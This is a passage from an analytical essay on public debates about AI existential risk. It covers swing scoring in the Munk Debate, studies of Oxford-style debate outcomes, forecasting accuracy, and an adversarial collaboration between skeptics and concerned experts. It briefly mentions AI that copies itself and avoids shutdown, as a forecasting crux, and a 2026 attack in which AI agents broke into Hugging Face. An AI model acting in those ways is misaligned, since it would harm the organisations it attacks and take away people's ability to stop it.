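The proponents in Toronto started with 67 percent support, so keeping an extra 1 percent of their supporters was worth 0.67 points to them, while converting an extra 1 percent of their opponents was worth only 0.33. Swing scoring therefore gave them more reason to reassure people who already agreed with them than to win over opponents.

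The skeptics had the opposite incentive. They needed to win over only the least committed of the other side's supporters, and the easiest way was to offer a respectable position close to the one those supporters already held. LeCun argued that the danger was real enough to need engineering and that engineers would do it. A worried listener could accept that view while giving up much less than Mitchell's required. If the side with the most votes at the end had won, the skeptics would have had to convert more than a quarter of the proponents' supporters, and moderation alone might not have been enough.

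Scoring by swing also lets a few dishonest voters decide a close debate. If 3 in every 100 voters had been firm skeptics who voted for the resolution at the start and against it afterwards, they would have produced the entire 3-point swing in the official Munk result. There is no evidence that anyone did this.

When the audience can answer "undecided", both sides can gain. *Conversational Flow in Oxford-style Debates* (Zhang, Kumar and colleagues, 2016) describes a debate on the motion "Millennials don't stand a chance" in which one side gained 20 points and the other 5. Speakers do best by appealing to the undecided, who have probably thought about the subject less than most. Judging by the Harvard survey, they may also be the easiest to persuade about AI risk.

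### Speakers and partners

Organizers look for people who disagree strongly, so the Toronto debate had one speaker who compared the risk to an asteroid strike and another who put it above 10 percent. The median estimate among AI researchers surveyed later that year was 5 percent, and someone with that view would have fit poorly on either team.

Sharing a vote also discourages partners from disagreeing in public. LeCun and Mitchell disagreed about how soon human-level AI might come, but neither had anything to gain by arguing about it on stage. If the resolution had been about timing, LeCun would have joined Bengio and Tegmark against Mitchell, and the audience would have heard one skeptic cross-examine the other on the assumption that mattered most to her case.

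People who dislike the format avoid it. Pinker turned Alexander down, and Altman and Amodei never answered Shapira. The public therefore hears from the skeptics who enjoy being on stage, and their arguments may not be the best that skeptics have.

### The host's interest in conflict

A series that sells tickets or advertising needs a contest. According to Zhang and colleagues, *Intelligence Squared* is popular partly because of the moment when the moderator reveals the result of the vote, so the vote serves as entertainment as well as measurement.

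Rudyard Griffiths got more out of the Munk speakers in interviews before the debate than in the debate itself. LeCun admitted in his interview that his safe design was untested. Munk Debates released the interviews as a podcast episode on July 4, 2023, twelve days after the debate. Griffiths asked the questions both times, so the setting probably explains the difference. In the interview, LeCun had no opponent who could use the admission against him.

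A host's interest in conflict doesn't always determine what gets published. Patel published the conversation between Kokotajlo and Erdil even though they agreed on more than he had expected.

### No penalty for a wrong prediction

On stage, a bold forecast brings attention at once, and a failure brings embarrassment years later, if anybody remembers. Forecasting tournaments correct for this with a scoring rule. A common one, the *Brier score*, charges a forecaster who announced the probability *p* a penalty of (1 − *p*)² if the event happens and *p*² if it doesn't. Someone who privately believes the probability is *q* then expects to pay

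*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*²

which is smallest when *p* = *q*. A person who believes 20 percent and says 20 percent expects a penalty of 0.16. Saying 90 percent for effect raises it to 0.65. A debater faces nothing like this, and for one who wants attention, 90 percent is the better line.

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament in 2022 that included questions about AI risk. The 169 participants were subject experts and *superforecasters*, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the forecasts on the 38 of 172 questions that now have answers. Both groups underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The experts had given this an 8.6 percent chance, and the superforecasters 2.3 percent. Across four AI benchmarks,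 the experts gave the actual results an average probability of 24.6 percent, and the superforecasters 9.7 percent.

Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and a person's accuracy had almost no correlation with their estimate of existential risk. The results therefore don't support the conclusion that people who worry more about AI are better forecasters. Experts also expected faster progress than superforecasters did in green technology, where both groups were too optimistic. Experts predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters predicted $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. A scoring rule would make speakers more careful about claims such as LeCun's five-year bet against language models, but so far an audience could not use the scores to decide whom to believe about extinction.

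### What wins an Oxford-style debate

Two groups of researchers have used transcripts of the American *Intelligence Squared* series to test the claim that debates reward only performance. Zhang and colleagues studied 108 debates from 2006 to 2015 and counted the side with the larger swing as the winner. They defined each side's talking points as the 20 words that most distinguished its opening statements from its opponents'. They then measured how much of the later discussion each side spent on its own talking points and on the other side's.

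Both sides talked less about their own points once the discussion began. The drop was slightly larger for the eventual winners, but that difference could easily be luck. Winners also took up more of their opponents' new points than losers did, and this result was clearer. The measure was based on words that one side introduced during the discussion and the other side then used at least twice. Three people read a sample of 50 such words in context and found that 37 referred to a shared point. In 26 of those 37 cases, the other side had taken up the point to challenge it.

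A model using these patterns predicted the winner 63 to 65 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing, and one based on applause and laughter was right 60 percent of the time. Models based on how much each side spoke or which words they used did no better than chance. So answering the other side apparently helped, while talking more did not. That counts against the charge, although a speaker can challenge a point effectively without being right about it.

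Wang, Beauchamp and colleagues (2017), in *Winning on the Merits*, tried to separate content from style in 118 debates from the same series. For style, they counted features such as pronouns, questions, hedges and emotional words. For content, they used a model that sorted each debate into about 14 topics and labeled each topic strong or weak for each side, choosing the labels that best explained who won. In tests on debates the model had not seen, predictions based on style alone were right in 78 debates (66 percent). Adding topic strength raised that to 87 (74 percent).

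The nine extra debates are the main evidence that content matters, but this evidence is weaker than it looks. In a new debate, the model infers which topics are strong from the way people talk about them, so its measure of content is partly a measure of style. Wang and colleagues also report that winners used more strong topics than losers, 59.5 percent against 54.5. But they calculated those figures after training the model on every debate, including the results, so it would tend to rate the winning side's topics as stronger.

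A check with human readers avoids that circularity. Three people who did not know the results read the arguments from 20 debates and judged which side was strong on each topic. They rated the eventual winners strong on 44 percent of the coherent topics and the losers strong on 30 percent. They often disagreed with one another, with an agreement score of 0.32, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They also read the speakers' own words, so good phrasing could have swayed them as it swayed the audience. Still, all three independently favored the winners, which is hard to explain if the results depended only on delivery.

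About 31 percent of topics were strong for both sides, and a crux is likely to be one of these, since thoughtful people disagree about it. Winners often left such a topic for one that was strong for them and weak for their opponents, which is worrying for anyone who hopes that a debate will reach a crux. When winners changed the subject, they moved to a topic that favored them 61 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for losers. Mitchell's turn from extinction to misinformation and bias looks like an example. Audiences may thus reward speakers for avoiding the hardest question as well as for answering the other side.

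Both studies measure winning by swing, which favors the side that starts with less support. Zhang and colleagues say that comparing votes before and after a debate separates persuasion from the audience's prior leaning, but the comparison removes only the starting level from the score, not the underdog's advantage. Some of the habits associated with winning in the models could therefore be habits of underdogs, who have to attack what the audience already believes. Neither study tested debates about AI risk separately. Style may matter more in a debate about an unprecedented catastrophe than in one about refugees or the death penalty, where speakers can cite figures.

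### An undebate in Toronto

Six days after the Munk Debate, on June 28, 2023, the consultant Misha Glouberman planned to hold what he called an "undebate" about AI in the same city. In Now Playing Toronto's *Our First Public Undebate* (2023), he objected that debate makes people defensive and more interested in their side winning than in learning anything. An undebate also starts from a disagreement, but the speakers work together on the question "why do we see things differently?"

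The speakers were to be the economists Joel Blit of the University of Waterloo and Viet Vu of the Dais, a policy institute. They would talk for about 90 minutes, and audience members would have short conversations with each other. The podcast *You Are Not So Smart* was to carry the recording. Its host, David McRaney, had discussed the limits of "debating that involves lecterns" with Open to Debate (2023) that March. None of the podcast's listed episode titles mentions the undebate, though the recording may have appeared under another name.

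The event is a poor comparison with the Munk Debate because its subject was whether AI would soon transform the economy or was overhyped, which two economists can discuss without either implying that the other is endangering humanity. The announcement mentioned no audience survey, so even a full recording would reveal little about whether anyone changed their mind.

### Eight weeks with the other side

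Three weeks before the Munk Debate, the Forecasting Research Institute finished a far more thorough attempt at the same idea, an *adversarial collaboration* on AI risk that ran in April and May 2023. In an adversarial collaboration, opponents show that they can describe each other's views fairly, then agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published the results in 2024 in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

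The organizers recruited 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1 percent. They also recruited 11 concerned experts whom they expected to put the chance of existential catastrophe above 10 percent. Over eight weeks, the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants argued in an online forum. Every two weeks, each had a call with someone from the other group, and both had to summarize the other's position. Moderators stepped in when exchanges became combative.

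The estimates of an existential catastrophe by 2100 hardly moved:

| Median estimate | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |

The concerned group's estimate went from 250 times the skeptics' to 167 times. Even this narrowing overstates how much the groups persuaded each other, because three of the six concerned participants who lowered their figures said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take the risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. At Harvard, an hour with Soares raised the average estimate by 6 points, while the skeptics in this study spent a median of 80 hours and moved by 0.02 points. The skeptics had less room to move in points because they started so near zero, but they also heard replies to the arguments, which the Harvard audience mostly did not.

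Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the gap. At the end, each group listed the other's best arguments much as the other group did. This is evidence that skeptics, at least among skilled forecasters, are not simply people who have not heard the case for risk.

The participants and organizers then searched for cruxes, and came up with about 250 candidates. Rosenberg and colleagues measured each one by how much its answer should be expected to change somebody's estimate. Take a concerned person at 25 percent who sees a 1 in 5 chance of some reassuring discovery by 2030. The discovery would cut the estimate to 6.2 percent, and its absence would raise it to 29.7. The two possibilities average out to the starting figure, as they must:

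0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 ≈ 25

One of the most informative questions the project could find was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by 2030 that AI could copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down. For the median pair of opponents, learning the answer would be expected to narrow a gap of 22.7 points to about 21.5. The change is small partly because the skeptics' estimates were low. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1 percent cannot consistently expect more than a 1 in 10 chance of later putting it above 1 percent, because that alone would make the present estimate higher than 0.1 percent.

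Each group also had its own cruxes. The concerned participants cared most about progress in alignment research. The skeptics wanted to see lethal technologies or real cases of AI seeking power, since they gave little weight to theoretical arguments with many steps. A debate can therefore address one speaker's crux without persuading the other, as happened when Hotz kept pressing the question of whether AIs could trust each other. AI's near-term economic effects and its progress on many particular abilities, which people often argue about in public, were weak cruxes for both groups. The 2026 attack on Hugging Face is much closer to what the skeptics had asked for, though agents breaking into a company is not the same as an AI that copies itself and can't be shut down.

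The project found agreement that a yes-or-no vote would have hidden. Both groups gave about a 90 percent chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields by 2100. The skeptics gave a 30 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction, a huge fall in population or widespread misery within the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40 percent. Much of the dispute was about speed. The median date by which AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the skeptics. The skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group reasoned from the extinction of many large animals after humans arrived. Eight weeks of discussion revealed these starting points but did not change them.

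The organizers chose these 22 people because they disagreed, so the sample is unusual as well as small. Scholars who have collaborated with their opponents on other subjects report somewhat more change in beliefs. In a survey described in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 percent said beliefs had shifted, 24 percent said they had not, and 41 percent said it was complicated. Those scholars could often run an experiment together, whereas nobody can run one to find out whether a catastrophe will happen before 2100.

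Later projects covered nearer events. METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a pilot in which 8 experts and 10 superforecasters predicted what would follow if AI sped up AI research, the question that later divided Kokotajlo and Erdil. In spring 2026 the institute asked a larger panel when AI would beat strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a median answer of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, assuming it happens this century. These experts were not chosen for being worried, so the near agreement doesn't mean the two camps of 2023 have converged. The panel answered before AI solved the Navier-Stokes problem.
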